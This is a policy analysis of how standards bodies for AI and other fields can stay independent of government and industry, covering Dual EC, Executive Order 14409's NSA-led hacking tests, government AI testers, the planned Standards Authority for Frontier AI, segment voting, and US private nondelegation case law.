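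Committee habits also helped Dual EC gain acceptance. Felten noted that successful standards committees often accept a proposal with one determined supporter if it "seems harmless". Dual EC seemed harmless because it was only one of four options, and NIST then copied much of X9's text without re-examining it. NIST also worried about existing users, since the Defense Department already had products with Dual EC. That was a weak reason to keep NSA's points as the default because, as Preneel observed, two computers can communicate without generating random numbers in the same way.

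The process was also less open than it looked. X9 sold its standards, which discouraged academics from reading them, and NIST kept poor records of how it had answered objections. In *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, Tanja Lange, who co-wrote the Dual EC history, complained that people thought NIST had developed algorithms that came from NSA. Cryptographers who knew that NSA had written Dual EC would have had a reason to look harder at its two points.

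### The safeguards that followed

NIST told the reviewers it would now require its standards to acknowledge all of NSA's contributions and authorship. In its process document, NIST (2016) committed to being transparent about where methods come from, stating precisely what each method is supposed to protect, and having enough expertise to make independent decisions. It also acknowledged that following formal processes is "necessary but insufficient". In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit methods that could resist quantum computers, and it published the first three resulting standards in 2024.

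Other bodies became more suspicious of NSA. The agency proposed two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, to ISO. Experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel worried that NSA was promoting the methods because it could break them. After three years of closed meetings, NSA agreed to drop all but the most powerful versions, according to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters story from September 2017. NSA said it firmly believed the methods were secure, and nobody had shown otherwise.

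ISO's experts had asked the question that NIST missed, and NSA had to satisfy them instead of asking for trust. But a body that rejects whatever it cannot verify will sometimes reject useful advice, and NSA may have been offering a good method, as it had with its internal changes to the Data Encryption Standard.

### Executive Order 14409

NSA now has a central role in testing AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes how it works:

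1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. NSA's director, after consulting other national security officials, decides which models reach it. These become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early.

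The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which the White House had finalised by 4 August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

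The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while officials with security clearances keep the final decision. The proposal deals well with conflicts of interest involving AI developers, since the centres don't depend on them for money. It does less to make the assessors independent of NSA, because the centres it has in mind already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which NSA is part of.

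NSA may also have mixed motives, as it did with encryption. It breaks into foreign networks, so it could benefit from a model that is good at hacking and might prefer to keep weaknesses it uses out of the tests. There is no public evidence that NSA has acted this way on AI, but the classified threshold would make such evidence hard to find.

It is also unclear whether companies can really refuse. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) reported that they could decline without penalty, but TechTarget (2026) doubted that this would hold for companies seeking government contracts. The government had already forced Fable 5 offline in June. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of US companies, apparently at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that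 the order has in effect created involuntary licensing, and that even the administration does not know what a company has to do to pass.

OpenAI may have had its own safety reasons for a limited release, but it received the request soon after seeing a competitor lose access to its own product. Because of that timing, the request could put pressure on OpenAI without an explicit threat.

### Government testers and those who rely on them

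NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before and after release. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards so that it can measure what a model can do, not only what the model usually refuses to do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can be classified.

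The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no power to block the release of an AI model. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that such institutes should help set standards because they have technical expertise and can convene companies. It adds that the British institute's evaluations produce scientific insights useful for standards.

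It is reasonable for a standards body to use the government's test results, but it could easily come to depend on them. Few private bodies can afford to test every leading model, and almost none can get a version without safeguards. Suppose a committee is deciding how much hacking ability should trigger extra security. If CAISI reports that a certain score marks the dangerous level, the members can either accept that threshold or guess at another. If the report is classified, most of them cannot check whether the test was sensible. The executive order lets officials share assessments with developers where appropriate, so a company's representative might know the government's view while an academic on the same committee does not.

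Government tests can also narrow the range of risks a standards committee considers, much as a mandate does. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directions. A committee that works from CAISI's results will have much more evidence on those risks than on others, such as discrimination or manipulation.

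An institute would reduce this dependence by releasing its methods and a sample of its tasks, as the British institute has done with Inspect, its open-source testing software. Universities could then repeat some of the work. A standards body could also base requirements only on findings that at least two separate testers had reproduced.

Testers also depend on developers. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet let the British institute test their models before release, although several had promised to months earlier. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

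An institute in this position has a reason to avoid embarrassing a developer. It might soften a report, delay it until after the release or choose tests that suit the developer. CAISI is especially exposed because, as Tom's Hardware noted in May, it has no permanent legal standing. No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn access after a critical report, but this offers little reassurance, because an institute that feared losing access would soften the report first. Outsiders would learn more from a record of what each institute asked to test, what it received and how long before release.

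CAISI is also exposed to political pressure. Its director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job in 2026 after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company. His successor has reason to be careful with both the developers and the White House.

### A cleared group that informs the tests

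Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose using government secrets in independent evaluators' tests without giving the government control of them. A small group with security clearances, inside the intelligence community, would help the evaluators improve their tests but would not write them. Nguyen was NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

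For example, the group might know that a foreign agency is attacking a particular kind of controller in water plants. It could advise the evaluators to test whether models can attack industrial controllers, without revealing how it knew. The evaluators would design the tasks, run them and score the results. They would report in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. The proposal calls for settling these tiers before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits. It warns that the evaluation body could otherwise become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies.

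They would also tie developers' funding to access. A company would commit to providing both for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This directly addresses testers' dependence on developers, although a company might still provide a model late or without enough technical help.

The proposal fits AI tests better than it would have fitted Dual EC. Evaluators can judge whether a suggested hacking task is realistic even if they do not know why the group suggested it, whereas NIST could not tell from inspecting NSA's elliptic curve points whether they were safe. A bad test suggestion would also usually waste time rather than plant a hidden flaw.

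The weaker points are these:

- The line between informing and writing is thin. NSA did not write all of NIST's standard either, but it supplied the two numbers that mattered. A group that recommends a subject, a difficulty level and a pass mark has written most of the test.
- The group could influence the tests by keeping quiet. If it never mentions a weakness that its own agencies exploit, the evaluators will not know that anything is missing.
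- Intelligence agencies would employ its members and could end their careers, so the members would have little reason to contradict them.
- Officials would presumably decide what to classify, and could hide a result that embarrassed the government or a favoured company.

Rules could address some of these problems. The evaluators could log every suggestion, an unclassified reason for it, and their response, and publish the number they rejected each year. A few of their own staff could hold clearances and check the secret evidence. Lipner's advice on encryption also applies here, so any conclusion that rests on classified work should have a public evaluation that reaches the same result. These rules would not reveal what the group chose not to mention, so the evaluators would still need to look for dangers on their own.

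### Warning signs

No single sign proves that a government controls a standards body, but each of these is a reason to ask for the records:

- **Nobody will say who wrote an important part of the text.** NIST's documents did not name NSA as the source of Dual EC.
- **The body cannot check advice that independent experts dispute.** NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when it kept Dual EC.
- **A known flaw stays in the default, and the fix is optional.** Users of Dual EC could generate their own points, but the validation tests required NSA's.
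- **The body abandons its usual procedure soon after a threat.** The international accounting board dropped its consultation in October 2008.
- **One official sets a secret threshold and decides who meets it.** Executive Order 14409 gives NSA's director both roles, according to the Federation of American Scientists.
- **Companies comply with a "voluntary" request whose criteria nobody has published.** OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 within weeks of the order against Fable 5.

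## When the regulated developers sit on the body

A standards body can be free of government control and still not make its own decisions, because the companies bound by its standards may have more influence over it than any ministry. This kind of capture is a particular risk in AI because a few frontier developers own the most capable models, employ many of the people who understand them, and could pay a standards body's whole budget from a small part of their revenue.

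### How capture works

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually organises better than a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose a testing requirement would cost six developers $10 million a year each and be worth 50 cents a year to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $150 million a year and the developers would lose $60 million. Each developer would still have reason to send two engineers to every meeting, but nobody would attend for 50 cents. George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971 and argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They sometimes want strict rules, because an expensive requirement can keep out smaller rivals.

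Regulated developers' advantage in a standards body begins with attendance, because meetings go on for years and participants pay for travel and often for membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer organisation BEUC, as saying that a company with branches in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each one and seek a place on each delegation.

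Companies that attend can also supply the standard's text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its existing internal policy, and the closer the finished standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

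Developers also hold most of the evidence. Suppose a developer tells a committee that a proposed hacking test would wrongly flag a third of harmless models. The other members can ask for the results, but they cannot repeat the test without the models. The company can gain from this without lying, by presenting only the studies that support its position.

The prospect of a future job can also influence evaluators. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them, but not to the other companies they rated. An evaluator who hopes to join an AI laboratory has a similar reason to be lenient. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues of 336 lawyers at the SEC, the American securities regulator, mostly supported the idea that ambitious lawyers enforce the law harder to show private employers their skill.

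Members' past jobs also matter, but they don't always lead members to favor their former industry. Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna found in 2013 that members of FASB, the American accounting board, were more likely to propose fair-value methods if they came from financial services. Banks had lobbied against those methods in 2009.

### What only the developers know

A committee without developers would lack some of the knowledge it needs, because only developers have it. A model's score on a hacking test can vary greatly with its tools, its time limit and the wording of the task. The engineers who built the model have seen how it behaves under thousands of such variations, including in versions that outsiders never receive. Without their help, a committee could easily write a test that misses a dangerous ability or that nobody can run in practice.

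The European Commission uses this argument to defend JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards. It acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry supplies most of the participants but called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical".

The argument supports giving developers a hearing, and probably a place in the drafting groups, but it is a much weaker reason to give them most of the votes. An engineer can explain how a test works without deciding what score is too high for release. In practice the two tasks overlap, because the choice of benchmark can have the same effect as changing that limit, so the other members need enough expertise to notice when it does.

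### What happens when a government holds back

A government that leaves a committee to protect its independence also removes a counterweight to the developers. As a rough illustration, suppose a committee settles on the average of what its participants want, weighted by the number of full-time staff each side assigns. Developers assign 12 people and want two weeks of outside testing before release. The government assigns six and wants eight weeks, and campaigners assign two and want ten. The committee would require 4.6 weeks. If the government leaves and nothing else changes, the requirement falls to about 3.1 weeks.

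Real committees do not calculate averages, but the party with the most staff gains most from any empty seat. The United States is also weakening its own ability to counter the developers' influence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, the government's testing centre, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Independent evaluation firms do not fill the gap, since developers can limit their access or stop using them. Committees therefore have to rely more on the evidence about frontier models that developers choose to share.

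Not all the developers wanted this. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But a company can sincerely want stronger government testing and still gain influence when the government fails to provide it.

A government can leave the content of a standard to experts and still contribute resources. It can publish its own test results and pay for consumer groups and small firms to attend, as the European Commission does. These grants make the recipients somewhat dependent on the government, but that is often less dangerous than letting companies dominate a committee where they already have more staff than everyone else.

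### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC, the private associations that run JTC 21, publish no list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they took part, and found 143:

| Group | People | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
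| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the list. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most of the European companies had only one person on the list. A few multinationals had larger groups, with four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei.

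The count is useful because there is no official one, but it includes only people who mention the committee online. Consultants who sell advice on AI standards have more reason to do that than civil servants do. Outsiders don't know the full membership, so they can't tell how typical the 143 are. The majority also depends on counting every consultancy as industry. Some may work for public bodies or small firms, but consultants don't have to reveal their clients, which is part of the complaint.

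A list of employers also doesn't show who spoke, who drafted or whose proposals succeeded. To find out, Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards. One anonymous interviewee had seen people from seven countries raise their hands and give very similar opinions, and later realised that "they all have the same line manager". Another had attended meetings as the only European. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, said that global companies wanted European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements.

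These accounts come from a small group that a campaigning organisation chose, and they do not identify a clause that companies weakened. The best-documented decision went against the preference Hallensleben described, when the Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard. The number of company participants mattered less on that question because the Commission had a firm position and could refuse the result.

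The European Commission says that civil society has clearly more experts on this committee than on committees for other safety laws. That may be true, but it is hard to verify. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission department responsible for AI replied that it had no documents showing them.

Roberts and Ziosi offer broader evidence from 50 interviews. They worried that insiders would defend their own institutions, so they included people who use standards and people from rival organisations as well as those who write standards. Participation was one of the four main problems the interviewees identified. This shows that concern about participation extends beyond campaigners, but the study did not measure how participation changed the standards.

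Stronger evidence of influence comes from outside AI. In a 2006 study, Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, and did not appear to do the same for other commenters. In a 2012 study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, Timothy Simcoe linked the growing commercial stakes of the 1990s to slower agreement on standards. Commercial interests may therefore delay a standard even when no single company prevails.

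Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on preventing regulatory capture, set a demanding test for proving that capture has occurred. A researcher should show what the public interest required, how policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted to bring about the shift. The evidence on JTC 21 does not meet that test. It shows that companies have the means to capture the committee, but the secrecy of the drafts makes it difficult to find out whether they have done so.

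### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, an idea that came from a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies were already discussing it before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. A few days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

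On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies tentatively planned to call the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* recounts that they had originally wanted federal oversight but changed course after the White House's draft order on an AI regulator stalled. The authority would have no government supervisor.

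The fullest summary of the plan, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for a Chinese financial news site, adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. It lists four main functions:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
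- spell out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, but the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The working group had not settled who could join, or whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing and wanted to supplement its work, but nobody had decided how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

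The group had discussed several well-known people for senior posts, some of whom it had not yet approached. They included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and former White House technology advisers from the Trump and Biden administrations. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

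The three companies do not appear to have announced the authority's launch by early December 2026, although some news aggregators have described it as already operating. They have also not explained how it would enforce its standards. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, but the law requires brokerages to join FINRA, while a developer that disliked a finding by the AI authority could leave. Contracts could make leaving harder, for example by requiring members to accept published findings for a fixed period, and insurers or government buyers could insist on certification. None of the reports mentions such arrangements.

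The authority's relationship to the White House Accord is also unclear. If the authority goes ahead, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could bring finished texts to the Accord's meetings, and Meta, Nvidia and xAI would be responding to texts they had not helped write.

### The laboratories' case and its critics

Hassabis argues that industry should pay because testing is expensive. The laboratories also argue for coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a conference in September that companies should be able to coordinate so that they have enough time to work safely. Without coordination, a company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. The three companies can also fairly tell their critics that they asked for a federal supervisor and did not get one.

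Nuclear power offers some support for industry self-regulation. Live Science's opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities created in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Each company knew that another accident anywhere would threaten them all, so they agreed to inspect one another. But INPO had a regulator behind it. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. An AI authority without a government supervisor would have peer pressure but no regulator able to shut down a member's operations.

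Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by CNA, he argued that the real disagreement was about who writes the rules, who may take part and whom the rules protect. He was not objecting to standards themselves. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that in November Cohere signed the Paris Call, an international declaration, and joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in promising to develop and follow common technical standards.

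Gomez has an interest in the outcome because he runs a smaller competitor, but his argument does not depend on his motives. If a compulsory evaluation cost $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of it, while one with $200 million would spend 2.5 per cent. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has made a related complaint, likening the exemption of such cooperation from competition law to "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

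The reported plan would at first test only the most capable models, sparing many smaller developers. This partly addresses the complaint about cost but not the one about participation, because a company outside the first round might have no say in standards that apply to it two years later. Under the plan, a body that the company's largest competitors created would set the threshold for testing, and so decide when the standards start to apply to it.

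The Brookings commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) appeared on 1 July, before the plan for the authority became public. It responded to the June meeting of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, where AI executives had called for common standards. It recommends that governments accept the offer, but that they and civil society take part in the process and that the results be enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore the task force's standards risk being blacklisted, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them.

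As reported, the authority's design would fail the second condition, and nothing published so far shows that it would meet the first. Brookings also wants standards to cover competition, such as outside developers' access to models and computing power. This is harder to combine with a safety body because developers would have stronger commercial reasons to resist a standard that opened their systems to rivals, and the dispute could delay tests that most of them might agree on. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are donors, but its recommendations would reduce those companies' control.

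### Balance rules and public majorities

Limiting each group's share of the seats is the most common protection against capture. The usual test at ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is that no single interest category should make up more than a third of a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority of any other committee. On a 50-person safety committee, developers could hold at most 16 seats.

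Such limits work only if the categories match members' real interests. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a cloud company that sits as a "user" of AI may profit when a developer does. Companies can also change the balance by joining just before a vote. In August 2007 Sweden's standards body voted on whether to support a Microsoft document format as an international standard. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined shortly before the vote and helped it pass. The body annulled the result, but only because one participant had voted more than once. The actual problem was that new members could vote immediately, which a six-month waiting period would have prevented.

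Some bodies apply the same idea to their boards. FINRA, for example, has more public governors than industry ones. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from public priorities. A professor might join as an independent member and start advising an AI laboratory in the second year. Annual checks, a ban on owning developers' shares and a waiting period before taking a job with a developer would help. The body would also have to define independence before appointing members. Christiano, for example, has ties to both a developer's foundation and the government's testing centre, so he could count as independent under one reasonable definition but not another.

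### A ballot by segments

NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American power grid, lets many companies vote but limits the influence they gain from their numbers. It divides voters into ten segments, including transmission line owners, generators, traders, large customers, small customers and government bodies. A company and its affiliates get at most one vote per segment, but a company with several kinds of business can vote in several segments. A ballot counts only if at least three-quarters of the registered voters respond.

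For each segment, NERC divides the yes votes by the total of yes and no votes. It then averages these fractions, and a standard passes if the average reaches two-thirds. A segment with 100 voters counts for no more than one with ten. A segment with fewer than ten voters counts for less, with each voter worth a tenth of a full segment. If segment *i* has *yᵢ* yes votes out of *vᵢ* votes cast, its weight *wᵢ* is the smaller of 1 and *vᵢ*/10, and the result is

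Σ *wᵢ*(*yᵢ*/*vᵢ*) ÷ Σ *wᵢ*.

NERC's stated aim is that no two segments can dominate a decision and no single one can defeat it.

Suppose an AI standards body has 50 voters in five segments: 30 developers (60 per cent), eight business customers, five researchers and auditors, five civil society groups and two public authorities. The table compares an ordinary count, a ballot in which all five segments have equal weight, and a ballot that applies NERC's reduction in weight for small segments. It assumes that everyone votes and that each method requires a two-thirds majority.

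| Who votes yes | Ordinary count | Equal segments | NERC's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 60%, fails | 20%, fails | 33.3%, fails |
| All developers and four customers | 68%, passes | 30%, fails | 46.7%, fails |
| All developers and all customers | 76%, passes | 40%, fails | 60%, fails |
| All developers, customers and authorities | 80%, passes | 60%, fails | 66.7%, just passes |
| Everyone except the developers | 40%, fails | 80%, passes | 66.7%, just passes |

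If every vote counts equally, the developers need only four allies to pass a standard and can block anything they dislike. When each group carries equal weight instead, they need at least some support from three other groups and cannot block a standard that the rest strongly support. The public authorities' two votes then decide a fifth of the result, which gives others a reason to seek their support but is too little to pass or stop a standard alone. A government could therefore vote in such a body without controlling it.

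NERC's reduction for small segments suits an AI body less well. Only the developers' segment has ten or more voters, so the reduction raises its share of the result from a fifth to a third. United developers could then block a standard if one vote were lost among the other groups. The reduction has a good purpose, though. With equal segments, each public authority carries as much weight as 15 developers, so a company seeking influence could save money by winning over one small group. An AI body could keep the weights equal but require at least ten voters in every segment, and pay for those who could not otherwise attend.

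The body should also not copy NERC's rule that lets one company vote in several segments. Under that rule, Google could vote as a developer, a business customer and perhaps a research organisation. A segment ballot also doesn't change who writes the draft. Most of NERC's segments represent parts of the electricity industry, so its ballot protects different kinds of companies from each other more than it protects the public from the industry.

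### Separate money for writing and testing

The Council on Foreign Relations proposes splitting a standards body's work into three separately funded parts. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations.

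This split answers much of Hassabis's argument about cost. Testing frontier models requires expensive computing, but writing standards mostly takes people, meetings and time. The international accounting board, for example, took in less than £30 million in 2025. A government or a group of foundations could provide a similar sum without money from developers.

Separating testing from standard-setting would remove a conflict of interest inside the body. An organisation that earns fees from tests has a reason to write standards that require more tests, or to avoid findings that would drive its customers away. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards, certify auditors and perhaps run tests, so the companies would have to decide early how far to separate these jobs.

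The council's rule that no money from an AI company should influence the standards is probably too strict if it excludes a compulsory levy. A developer that cannot withhold its payment has little leverage, as the American accounting levy shows. Money from outside the companies is not always neutral either. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and government grants could make the body dependent on ministers. A levy set by law for several years, with reserves, would avoid more of these problems than any single donor could.

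Better pay and career prospects for evaluators would help for the same reason. The council recommends scholarships in exchange for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that keep evaluation from becoming a step towards a job at a laboratory.

### Disclosure and appeals

Outsiders could judge a committee's balance much better if it published who employs each participant, which clients any consultants work for, and where each major proposal came from. The Internet Engineering Task Force already keeps public archives of its mailing lists and drafts, in which authors usually give their affiliation. CEN and CENELEC keep such details confidential.

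Some secrecy is useful because engineers may admit a product's weaknesses more readily if journalists can't quote them. A committee could keep its discussions private but publish its members' names, interests and written proposals. It would also have to keep test questions and details of AI systems' dangerous abilities confidential.

Public enquiry gives European standards some outside scrutiny, and ETUC points out that people can comment without joining their national standards body. This helps groups without the resources to attend years of meetings. But the draft is nearly complete by the time the enquiry opens, and JTC 21's calendar sets strict time limits for dealing with the comments.

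An appeal lets a losing party challenge the committee after a decision. ANSI requires the bodies it accredits to hear procedural appeals impartially. A civil society group could use one to show that a committee ignored its objection or that a member counted as a user worked for a developer. It could not normally ask the appeal panel to choose a stricter test. Still, a committee that expects an appeal has a reason to answer objections properly and record its answers.

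The panel must be independent of the people whose decision it reviews, and those most likely to need it must be able to afford to bring a case. Many American states fund an office that argues for household customers when regulators set electricity prices. An AI standards body could use part of its levy to employ a similar advocate, who could see the working papers and appeal in their own name.

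## What the law requires when private standards bind

A standards body can choose whether to balance its votes or pay for a public advocate. It has less freedom once a government makes its standards compulsory, because American law limits the power of private people to govern one another. As a rough rule, the more binding a private standard is, the more control the government must have over it. But the government mainly has to control the step that makes the standard binding, and it can often let the body write it.

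Constitutional limits apply when companies must follow a private standard. A purely voluntary standard raises no constitutional problem. A standard that only helps a company in court, as under California's law on AI verifiers, probably raises little problem, since a judge or jury still decides the case.

### Coal companies and the limit on private power

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilise the coal industry by letting part of it make rules for the rest. If the companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every other mine had to follow those limits. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to private competitors, whose interests often conflicted with those of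 the companies they would bind.

Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which decided the prices. Lawyers call the resulting limit the private nondelegation doctrine.

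The Court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private non-profit company estimates each quarter how much the fund will need. Under the FCC's rules, the estimate takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court still found the company "broadly subordinate", because it must follow the FCC's rules, anyone it harms can ask the FCC to review its decisions afresh, and the FCC keeps the final decision. An agency can therefore leave much routine work to a private body if the agency keeps the power to step in.

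The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be lawful on this view as long as its standards were voluntary. If Congress made them compulsory without an agency to supervise the authority, the arrangement would look much like the 1935 coal law, because Cohere would have to obey rules written by its largest competitors. Adding a supervising agency might not entirely solve the problem. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Congress could not give Amtrak, the passenger railway, a role in regulating the freight companies with which it competes for track time, even though Amtrak counts as part of the government.

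### The horse-racing cases

The most detailed recent rulings concern horse racing. In 2020 Congress recognised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and track safety. Five of its nine directors come from outside the industry, and industry fees fund it. The FTC, the consumer protection agency, supervises it. Congress copied the design from FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, which is also the model for Demis Hassabis's AI standards body.

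Unlike the SEC, which can change FINRA's rules, the FTC at first could not change the authority's. It had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the authority's rule on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's choice. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional. About six weeks later Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, in nearly the same words that apply to the SEC and FINRA.

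That settled the dispute over writing rules, at least in the appeals courts, where the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all accepted the amended arrangement. The Supreme Court then told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, and the two that have ruled again reached the same result on this point. In the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton praised the exchange between Congress and the courts that had produced the amendment.

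The courts still disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's powers to investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions, because it could use them "without the FTC's say-so". The Sixth Circuit upheld the same powers, reasoning that the FTC can write the rules for investigations and review every penalty afresh.

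In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, the US government's submission to the Supreme Court, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) defend the law using the example of a limit on how many times a jockey may strike a horse in a race. The authority watches the video and imposes a penalty, but the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. They argue that the authority has therefore, in practice, only made a recommendation.

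The example is persuasive for fines, which the FTC can suspend and cancel. It is less persuasive for searches, because a later review cannot undo a search. An AI standards body with power to demand a developer's unreleased model would face the same difficulty, since the developer could not recover its secrets after a leak. The FTC addressed part of the problem in December 2025, when it approved a rule requiring the authority to get FTC permission before issuing a subpoena or bringing a civil enforcement suit, although the authority had never done either.

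In August 2026, the government and the authority asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. The justices were due to consider in early December whether to take the case. In June, Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported that the law remained in effect, but an injunction still blocked the authority's enforcement in Louisiana.

### What the supervisor must be able to do

Under these rulings, an agency supervising a private body with binding rules is on safe ground if it can:

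- refuse a proposed rule because it disagrees with the policy;
- change or repeal a rule that it approved earlier;
- decide how the body conducts investigations, and require permission for the most intrusive steps;
- review any penalty afresh, and suspend it in the meantime.

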